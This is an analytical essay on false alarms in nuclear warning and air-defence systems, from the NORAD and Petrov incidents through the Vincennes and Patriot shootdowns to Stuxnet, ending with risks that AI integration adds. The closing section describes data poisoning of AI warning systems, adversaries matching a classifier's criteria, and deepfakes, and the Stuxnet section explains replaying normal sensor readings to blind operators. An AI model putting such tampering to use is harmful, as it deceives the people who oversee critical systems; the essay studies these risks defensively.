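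At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, 200 according to the National Security Archive. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. Then the screen showed land-based missiles coming, and later the Pentagon's command centre received a warning of submarine-launched ones. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology, reports that the reserve centre's screens showed no attack. The episode lasted roughly half an hour.

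Air Force personnel told the senators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers on the screens followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

The first reason depended on how the sensors were connected to the command posts. The satellites and the newest radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD, while the other radars reported only to NORAD. An officer at Strategic Air Command who doubted a report of land-based missiles could therefore check the satellite data directly, but had to rely on NORAD for data from the long-range radars.

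The military kept responding to the false warning after recognising the error. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. Under standing procedures, the conference prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. Hart and Goldwater also noted "an air of confusion" once officers knew the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

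The most famous story about these alarms probably dates from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the episode to 9 November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and the faulty chip could have produced the number 2,200. But it could not have produced 250, and Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. If June is right, Brzezinski nearly woke the president over a report that the command posts had discounted within minutes.

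Three days later NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack returned. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that the information was almost identical and that some bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later wrote to Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again under test, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

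NORAD then removed the space for missile numbers from the line-check message, added stronger error checks, and installed a display of its outgoing messages. GAO testified in 1985 that fixing a 46-cent chip, the test procedures and the test facility had cost over $16 million.

Official assessments of the danger differ. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. GAO reported in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that the forces had come "uncomfortably close" to premature reactions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same errors during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation could have ended worse. The senators are right about what happened on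 those nights, but the record does not show how much the outcome depended on nothing else going wrong at the same time.

Neither alarm really tested dual phenomenology, because the satellites and radars both showed nothing throughout. Officers found the error by comparing the sensors' own data with the processed version on the screen, which they could do only because some of the data bypassed NORAD's computers.

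### Petrov's five missiles, 26 September 1983

This time the false alarm came from a sensor system. The Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, the kind of error that dual phenomenology is meant to catch.

Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up, he recalled in the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). The satellites reported five American missiles, one after another, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). In a 1999 interview relayed in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov spoke of 15 seconds of shock. By then an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. He decided in under five minutes, largely on a guess, that the launch report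 was false.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the warning was that it showed only five missiles. He told an interviewer in the Sun Journal that an American first strike would involve hundreds, so five made no sense. He also knew that the satellite system had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. But those radars would have detected real missiles only some minutes later, so the lack of a detection was weak evidence when he made his decision. He may also have relied on the operators who watched the satellites' pictures on monitors. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, notes that Petrov said in some interviews that the lack of confirmation from them helped him decide, and in others that he was forbidden to use their information.

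His accounts of his state of mind vary too. WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) quotes him as telling himself that he would not cause a third world war, and reports that he always attributed the decision more to gut feeling than to logic. In the Los Angeles Times interview, he said he had no time to think about starting a world war and called the decision 50/50.

If that figure is close to what he felt at the time, his superiors never heard it. According to the Sun Journal, he told them "in a firm voice" that it was a false alarm. His report was accurate, but it left out a doubt that might have changed what they did next.

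The Soviet designers' repairs to the software are much less well documented than the American fixes. One semi-official Russian account mentions a stern talk between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, though it dates the episode to July.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

There are good reasons to doubt the popular view that only Petrov's judgement prevented a computer error from causing a Soviet launch. Messmer (2025), for example, writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation".

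PIR Center's article relies on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general. According to Lata, the satellites had only just entered trial operation, and the military had not yet connected them to the system that controlled its forces. Petrov's duty was to pass the alarm on to the main warning centre, which would check it against other sensors before anyone told the leadership. The article calls the whole story propaganda, and Lata was writing 36 years later, so his letters are weaker evidence than documents from 1983 would be. Still, the point about rank is sound, because Petrov could not launch anything and at least three levels of command stood between him and a decision.

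Soviet war plans give a stronger reason for doubt. Some specialists on Soviet nuclear forces argue that the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, did not plan to launch on warning. It built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived. During the 1980s it worked towards launching while an attack was still arriving, but even then only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they are right, a satellite alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command that readied the missile forces to retaliate.

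Bruce Blair, whose launch timetable was described earlier, disagreed. He thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) give his view some support. They confirm that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared a Western first strike in 1983, though not all to the same degree. Frightened leaders are more likely to believe a warning and might depart from a plan. But their fear isn't evidence that they would have done so, and Perimeter, the one semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union did build in that decade, suggests otherwise. It could pass on launch orders if contact with the leadership failed, but its conditions appear to have included the detonation of nuclear weapons.

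The sceptics probably have the stronger argument. Had Petrov confirmed the attack, the radars would still have had time to contradict him, and to retaliate, his superiors would have had to ignore both the radars and their own plans. His decision had the narrower value of adding a human assessment to an alarm that the computer had sent up the chain without one, in a system whose designers were proud that computers did the assessing. He also could not have known that the levels above him would catch a mistake.

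The American cases fit the lesson about one man's judgement even less well, because officers at several command posts reached the same conclusion from data they could inspect. Petrov had no such data when he had to decide. If his screen had shown hundreds of missiles, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, he would have concluded from his main argument that the attack was real.

### The same clues after a merger

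The officers' clues came from separate sources, and a system that combined every channel into one assessment would affect some clues more than others. The right-hand column is an inference from how each clue worked.

| Clue | Where it helped | If one AI system merged the channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and radars that showed nothing | 1979 and 1980 | Disappears, unless separate lines still bring the raw data to the command posts |
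| Command posts with different numbers | 1980 | Disappears if every post receives the same assessment |
| Missile counts without a sensible pattern | 1980 | Probably weaker, since such a system turns untidy data into one coherent picture |
| An attack too small to make sense | 1983 | Survives if the screen still gives the number of missiles |
| Knowledge that the system was new and flawed | 1983 | Survives at first, then fades as the system builds up a good record |
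| Low political tension, which Wright thinks made officers sceptical | 1979 | Survives, but is absent in a crisis |

The evidence lost is mostly the kind that let the Americans determine within minutes that their warnings were false, leaving mostly the kind Petrov had, which by his own account gave him even odds that the attack was real.

If a display shows 200 missiles and no radar detects any, a merged system with access to both could flag the mismatch, and in November 1979 it could have done so faster than people did. It would not have prevented the chip's errors in June 1980. An AI system in place of NORAD's computers could have concluded correctly that there was no attack, but the chip would still have written 2s into the messages reporting that conclusion.

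An AI system's own mistakes would also be harder to spot. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, warns that such systems can fail on data slightly unlike their training data and pass on wrong information "under the guise of accuracy". Messmer adds that people struggle to reconstruct how a neural network reached its answer, and that operators may lack the time or information to challenge it. The chip's errors were recognizable because they were random. They appeared on some screens and not others, the numbers changed for no reason, and the sensors were unaffected. An error in an AI system's assessment could put the same plausible missile count on every screen.

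The most useful fix of 1980 was a rule that commands should not raise their readiness or move forces on processed data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued it that June, according to a Pacific Command history held by the National Security Archive. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo from the same month, also discusses the new procedures, but the government still withheld their content when it released the memo in January 2025. According to NORAD's chronology, the rule for bombers was looser. Strategic Air Command could act if NORAD declared medium or high confidence in a warning, or if the satellites or the submarine-warning radar reported an attack directly. If an AI system produced the confidence rating, the first condition would depend entirely on that system, and the second would remain a check only as long as the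 sensors' communication lines bypassed it.

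## Missile crews and misidentified aircraft: the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

American officers recognised that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false because some of their sensor data bypassed the faulty computers and they had a few minutes to compare it with the warnings. Air-defence crews often have less independent data and less time. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had labelled a fighter, although the ship's computers had largely correct data about it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that its computer had mislabelled as a missile. In both cases people decided to fire, and they believed what they had been told.

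### How a Tornado became a missile

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March and had just begun its descent at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so would have been aimed at them.

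The Patriot computer sorts tracks by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

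The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and their missile killed both men in the aircraft.

The identification system, IFF ("identification friend or foe"), should have prevented this. A ground unit sends a radio query, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, and a reply would have stopped the computer from classifying the Tornado as a missile, but none came. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a ground check and the navigator had checked his switches, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for aircraft without IFF. Coalition aircraft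 also used a simpler unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a power failure might well have disabled both modes.

Neither a missile nor an aircraft with broken IFF equipment replies to an IFF query. The computer had classified the track partly by the lack of a reply, so that silence gave the crew no separate reason to believe the symbol.

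The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without IFF, if they had understood that picture better.

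Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew's training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. It's hard to blame them for following their training, because waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

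In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defense secretary, reported that one of the two aircraft lost was classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The published summary doesn't explain how a fighter was mistaken for a ballistic missile, and it cautions that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

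In a third incident, the aircraft was the one that attacked. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot believed the battery was an enemy one and bombed a radar in response.

Messmer cites the Patriot as a system that "downed several friendly aircraft" despite having humans in the loop. It downed two, but she is right that having humans in the loop did not prevent this.

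The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot a substantial success overall. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. The crews wrongly destroyed two aircraft, which is a very low error rate per sortie. But real missiles were so rare that these two aircraft made up nearly one in five of the eleven targets the crews fired at. Neither published report mentions any real anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot battery.

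The Board found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft. The crews were trusting software that relied partly on the Mode 4 identification system, which the Board found had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same weakness many times, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

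The Board recommended more operator oversight and control of the Patriot, with changes to software, displays and training. The evidence supports this, but an extra person watching the same symbol would not have saved the Tornado. The Board also proposed safe return corridors for aircraft and better links between air-defence systems, which would have given that person something to check the symbol against.

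### What the Vincennes recorded and what its captain heard

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai on the morning of 3 July 1988 with some 290 people on board. The Iranian air force also used the airport. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it shot the airliner down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing everyone.

The cruiser carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track many objects at once. Its tapes survived, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare what the system recorded with what the crew said. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments. Because the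 American military was investigating itself, its conclusions about blame deserve some caution. The measurements are more reliable, because testimony from another American ship, the frigate Sides, supported the tapes' record of the airliner's climb and identification code.

| Time (GMT) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What people said or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6:50 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports an identification code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
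| 6:51 | 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells its regional command that an F-14 is approaching; one officer tells the captain it is possibly a commercial aircraft |
| 6:52 | 8,400 feet, then about 10,000 | Radio warnings to the aircraft give its altitude as 9,000 and then 10,000 feet |
| 6:53 | 11,000 feet, then 12,000 | Late in the minute, the captain hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54:05 | Above 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
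| 6:54:43 | 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The first error was attributing a military identification code to the airliner, which was sending only a code of the type that civil aircraft use. An operator briefly saw a military code on a separate indicator, which showed replies from an area he had selected. The area did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He probably saw a genuine signal from another aircraft, possibly a military one on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. The main computers, which matched each code to a track, never recorded a military code for the airliner.

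When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the crew member responsible for tactical information (the published report removes the name) began repeatedly announcing over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. Crist found no logical explanation and attributed the mistake to stress and fatigue. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Fogarty suggested a simpler explanation, that the man may have read out the aircraft's decreasing range and his listeners took the numbers for altitudes, or he may have confused the two himself.

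Another source of confusion was that the ship had first tracked the airliner under one number and then switched to another. A British warship's data link later used the old number for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and someone on the Vincennes briefly called up that number. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the cruiser later reported for its target, while the airliner was flying at about 380. But the strike aircraft was at 11,900 feet, so mixing up the numbers would not by itself explain the reports of a low, diving aircraft.

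Captain Will Rogers had set his own display to follow the gunboats and relied on a senior air-warfare officer to assess the aircraft. That officer accepted the spoken reports and passed them on. According to Crist, a glance at the console in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. On the voyage to the Gulf, Rogers had rearranged the team to put this trusted officer at his side, which left a less experienced man as the ship's air-warfare coordinator. Crist thought the change had removed a second check on the information.

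Other people had the right altitude at the time. The altitudes that radio operators gave in their warnings to the aircraft were rising and matched the computers' data. While the captain was hearing that the aircraft was descending, the Vincennes was automatically sending other ships an altitude of 12,500 feet. On the Sides, an operator concluded that the contact was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the scheduled airliner, and reportedly told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it.

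The regional command had agreed at 6:51 that the Vincennes could fire if warnings failed. The command was relying on the cruiser's own report of an F-14 and had no time to verify it, so its approval added another human to the chain but no new evidence.

That evening, the ship still reported that the target had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account, which had the aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its normal air corridor. The aircraft was climbing inside the corridor. Several crew members remembered a figure near 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get it out of his mind. Fogarty's team traced one such memory to 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling through that height. Without the tapes, the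 crew members' memories would have seemed to corroborate each other.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how military cadets use algorithmic advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe the Vincennes case differently. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They present the case as an example of the harm done by algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

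The official investigation contradicts this. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people still had to judge this. The radar operators couldn't even tell how large a contact was. According to Crowe, the track was originally labelled "unidentified assumed hostile". This label matched a regional instruction to treat every track originating in Iran as an assumed enemy. Crist later ordered that instruction to be corrected.

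Aegis recorded a steady climb, a civil-type code and a course inside a commercial air route. These data fitted an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used such codes and sometimes followed the same routes. Fogarty concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if the system had been his only source of tactical information. That claim is weaker than the one Kahn and colleagues make, but the evidence supports it.

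The computer gave the Vincennes crew no advice about the aircraft's identity, so they had none to reject. They thought they were passing on what their instruments showed. Training them to value algorithmic advice more highly would not have helped unless it also made them look at the numbers again. An officer watched the contact slowly climb and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark.

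Accounts also differ on how much the false descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from an airfield that fighters used, had not answered any warnings, and could have attacked within the next nine miles even at 13,000 feet. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

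Crist's view seems to fit the sequence of events better. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back when the aircraft reached that range. He fired after hearing that it was descending, which would have made an attack look much more likely. Crowe is right that the aircraft would have remained a suspected threat without the report of a descent, so accurate reporting might not have saved it. But when he writes that proof of its innocence "never came", he leaves out how much evidence was already on the ship's consoles.

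### More trust, less trust, and a second look

Less trust in the machine would probably have saved the Tornado, since a crew who doubted the symbol and waited a little longer might have seen the label change. On the Vincennes, it would have helped to trust the machine's altitude reading over a colleague's spoken report. A general instruction to rely more on computers could therefore have made the Patriot crew even quicker to fire, while the opposite instruction could have given the officers on the Vincennes another reason to believe each other.

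Calls for more human involvement also fit the Patriot case better than the Vincennes, where people were involved at every step and introduced the errors. The Patriot crew needed more involvement, provided that it came with more information.

In both cases a specific check would have been more useful than a general attitude. The Patriot crew needed to call someone who could see the friendly aircraft in the area, and the officer beside Rogers needed to look at his own console. The console would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, because the computer had recorded the altitude correctly and the error arose afterward. Looking again at the Patriot's screen would not have revealed the error, at least until the computer changed the classification, because the classification itself was wrong.

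Display design contributed to both mistakes. The Patriot symbol showed the crew how the system had classified an aircraft, but not how broad the criteria were. The Aegis consoles, by contrast, showed exact altitudes but left operators to compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The large screens used by the captain and his senior officers could not show altitude in real time, but they did show the "F-14" tag that an operator had attached to the airliner, which made the mistaken identification easier to see than the evidence against it.

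Crowe wanted designers to consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens, and to separate crucial information from the rest. Everyone would then have seen a label that contradicted the spoken reports. He also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm or reject important reports, particularly those that change the situation just before firing. But he reasonably considered it impossible to double-check every piece of data in battle. A check that takes a few seconds has to be reserved for facts that would reverse the decision, and on the Vincennes, whether the aircraft was climbing or descending was probably one of them.

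The four causes of false reports described earlier all arise in the machine or in the data that reach it. The Vincennes adds a cause that arises later, when people misreport a correct record as they read it and pass it on. This matters for a nuclear launch decision because, on Blair's timetable, the president hears about the attack on a call from a commander, who relies on officers who have read their screens. Rogers was in the same room as the consoles, with one person between him and the man announcing the descent, yet the altitude he received became wrong about 20 seconds before he turned the key.

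## When an attacker falsifies what operators see: Stuxnet and the tampering problem

The crew of the Vincennes could have seen that the airliner was climbing by checking the right console, but more careful checking would not have helped the operators at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Attackers had taken over the equipment that supplied their console's readings. The attackers' program, Stuxnet, was built to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while operators saw nothing unusual.

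*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The article relies on unnamed officials, and the US government had not admitted using such weapons at the time. The code is much better documented because security researchers analyzed it. Accounts of what the Iranian staff saw are mostly inferred from that code.

### What the control room saw

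*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study by a specialist in industrial control systems, describes two different attacks in Stuxnet's code. The earlier one, which the security company Symantec traces back to at least November 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. Operators would have seen the replayed readings on their screens, and any automatic alarms would have stayed silent because they used the same readings. The plant's own control program also received them and kept running.

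According to Symantec, a run could last about two hours, during which the code blocked any changes operators tried to make to the valves. So an operator who became suspicious for some other reason could not have stopped the attack from the control room. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a general theory of control by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), divides a working control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. During such a run, the operators at Natanz could still make decisions, but they would have lost sensing and intervention.

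The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges. In one run, it commanded them to spin about a third faster for 15 minutes. In the next, about a month later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and return to normal speed, which took 50 minutes. Sanger and CBS News both describe attacks on centrifuge speed that also sent the control room false signals of normal operation. Langner writes that this version suspended the plant's control program, so the speeds stored in the controller stopped updating. A display would have kept showing the last speed from before the attack, which would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. He calls the idea that this version replayed recorded readings the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He could not establish whether the control room displayed the speeds at all.

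The simpler method may be more worrying for early warning. Screens show no attack almost all the time, so a feed that had stopped updating could look normal. American officers have some protection because they see several missile launches on an ordinary shift and would eventually notice that they had stopped appearing. The line-check messages that NORAD sent continuously in 1980 were also meant to reveal a dead connection. A replayed recording could defeat both safeguards for a while, since it would contain plausible launches and the line would still be working.

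### Why the staff did not recognise an attack

The Iranians knew that centrifuges were breaking, but they had a good, ordinary explanation. The machines were an old and unreliable design, and up to ten per cent of them broke in a normal year, according to officials quoted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The plant's protection system shut off failing centrifuges and kept the rest running. Its main screen showed each shut-off centrifuge as a grey dot. An official press photograph from 2008 shows two of these dots, which don't seem to have worried anyone.

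Past experience gave engineers good reason to blame a broken centrifuge on poor manufacturing, and the attack was designed to exploit that judgement. One of the planners told Sanger they expected the Iranians to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Langner thinks the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but held back because the cause would then have been fairly easy to find. Sanger (2012) reports in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing.

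The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is less clear. Albright and colleagues estimated from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors' counts that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. They called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but did not rule out a batch of badly made machines. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. A year later their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), stated as fact that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges.

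Sanger instead dates a loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010. The inspectors' counts show no loss on that scale between late May and late August, though a brief one could have fallen between two counts. He also reports that the Iranians removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well, so the number removed may overstate the number that broke. Langner leaves the question open because no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The evidence that Stuxnet deceived operators is therefore stronger than the evidence of the damage it did.

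The signs that contradicted the screens were physical. Langner argues that experienced staff would have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets in the hall. There is no report that anyone did hear it. Sanger writes that, according to word circulating at the IAEA, the Iranians eventually distrusted their instruments so much that they had people sit in the plant and radio back what they saw. If this second-hand account is true, they had realized they needed evidence that didn't come from their instruments.

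Even so, the observers in the hall are not known to have found the cause. In 2010 a Belarusian anti-virus company came across the later version, which was much less carefully hidden, and researchers abroad then worked out what it was for. Langner believes a specialist who examined the traffic between the plant's computers and its controllers could have spotted the problem within hours, but someone would first have needed a reason to look there.

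### The Syrian air defences in 2007

Writers on cyberwarfare often cite an Israeli air raid on Syria as a second example of a falsified display. The raid itself is well established. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor, and Israel publicly acknowledged the attack in 2018.

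The claim about the displays has much weaker support. It originated in press reports based largely on unnamed officials and industry sources, which described electronic jamming, an attack on a radar site and possibly an intrusion into the Syrian air-defence network. Later retellings turned this into a story in which Syrian operators watched an empty sky on screens that Israel controlled. Neither government is known to have confirmed the claim, and researchers have no public code to examine, as they do for Stuxnet.

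Jamming usually fills a radar screen with noise, so the operators know that they can't see and may guess why. An intrusion that shows them a false picture of an empty sky gives no such warning. If Israel only jammed or bombed the radars, the Syrians were blinded but not deceived, and the raid offers little evidence about tampering. It's safer to base the argument on Natanz.

### How tampering differs from a fault

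Officers could recognise the faulty chip's errors in 1980 because they were random. An attacker would instead send every command post the same plausible number of missiles and alter the sensor data to match.

An attacker can also wait for a crisis before sending a false warning. Petrov doubted the alarm he saw partly because it showed only five missiles, so an attacker who had read about him would show hundreds. The clues that exposed the Cold War false alarms have been public for decades, and an attacker could design a warning to avoid each of them.

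Engineers can estimate how often a component fails by running it for long enough, but testing is less useful against tampering because an attacker can choose when it takes effect. The early version of Stuxnet attacked only when the plant met a specific combination of conditions. The rest of the time it let the legitimate program work normally, so an inspection would probably have found nothing wrong.

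Dual phenomenology is also vulnerable, because an attacker who can reach both the satellites and the radars, or the software that combines their data, can make their reports agree. The officers would then take the agreement as a reason for confidence.

A serious counterargument is that a consistent false picture is very hard to produce. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's creators must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges containing real uranium gas, and Sanger reports that the United States built replicas of the Iranian machines for this purpose. Even then, a change in how Iran arranged its centrifuges would have made the early version useless. Falsifying an American attack warning would mean faking satellite and radar readings and deceiving several command posts within the same few minutes. Each separate line of raw data makes this harder, so such lines are worth keeping even though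 none is tamper-proof.

Langner did not think it reasonable to expect such a sophisticated attack on a single high-value American target, "at least not in time of peace". That qualification matters because a nuclear warning is most believable during a war or when one seems imminent. Keeping a system off the internet is also not enough to protect it. Natanz had no internet connection, and contractors apparently carried Stuxnet in without knowing it.

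### Hiding an attack and inventing one

Stuxnet hid from operators something that was happening. Similar tampering with a nuclear warning system could hide an incoming attack, leaving a president unable to launch before the warheads landed. That would be a disaster for the country under attack, but it would not cause a mistaken launch, and the submarines could still retaliate. Tampering could lead to a wrong decision more indirectly, if officers discovered it during a crisis. They might reasonably wonder whether an attack was about to follow, and they could no longer trust the instruments they would need to find out.

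If an attacker falsified warning data to show a nuclear strike that wasn't happening, the result could be a wrong launch. The country shown as launching the strike would have little reason to do this, because it would be inviting a nuclear strike on itself. A third country or a terrorist group might have a motive but would probably be less able to do it. A faked strike is therefore less likely than it would seem from technical feasibility alone.

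An attacker can also use tampering to ruin operators' trust in their instruments. A participant told Sanger that the failures at Natanz were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". After a few centrifuges broke, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. Someone who planted occasional false alarms in a warning system could similarly teach its officers to doubt it, and they might then reject a true report.

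Whatever the attacker's purpose, the Iranian remedy is not available to a president. A president would have only minutes to notice that something was wrong and could check only instruments, whereas the Iranians had years and could walk into the centrifuge hall.

### What AI adds

An intruder doesn't need AI to falsify a warning, but AI gives an attacker additional places to interfere.

An attacker could tamper with the data from which a system learns. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute, warn of "data poisoning", in which someone alters the training data to change how the system behaves later. They also note that data relevant to nuclear decisions are extremely sparse. This scarcity makes poisoning more dangerous. Nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so a system meant to recognise one would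 have to learn largely from simulations, and anyone who could alter them would influence what the system identifies as an attack. In 1979, simulated data caused a false alarm by leaking onto live screens. Altered training simulations would be part of the system's normal working, so there would be no leak to discover.

An attacker can also mislead the system from outside, without tampering with it. The Tornado of 2003 happened to match the Patriot computer's broad description of a missile, and an adversary who knew such a description could deliberately try to match or avoid it. The software that Northrop Grumman was developing to remove false missile tracks is an obvious concern, because it might keep a real missile that resembled a false track off an officer's screen.

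Synthetic video and audio would deceive people directly. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article reposted by QOSHE, argues that a convincing fabricated recording, or deepfake, could persuade a leader that a first strike was under way. It also says that an AI-supported intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilisation. Its evidence is two recordings from the war in Ukraine. In the first, from 2022, President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. The second, from 2023, led people to believe that President Putin had declared a full mobilisation.

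These cases show that such fakes can circulate widely and that some people believe them, but they are weak evidence about a launch decision. Both were aimed at the public, and the article does not claim that either one deceived a government or entered a military warning channel. A video also can't produce a hot plume for a satellite to detect. Chaudhry and Klein go further and suggest that a compelling fake could push leaders to "default to a nuclear response" because they would have no time to check it. They report no test of this, and it is hard to reconcile with Chambers and colleagues' point that launching is never the default.

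A deepfake seems more dangerous as support for another false report than on its own. A fabricated speech or a faked intercepted call would corrupt analysts' judgement of whether an attack makes political sense, one of the few checks that doesn't depend on the sensors. If a satellite fault like the one in 1983 occurred an hour after a convincing fake video of the other side's leader announcing war, the officer on duty would have much less reason to doubt the warning on the screen, even if the video and the fault were unrelated.

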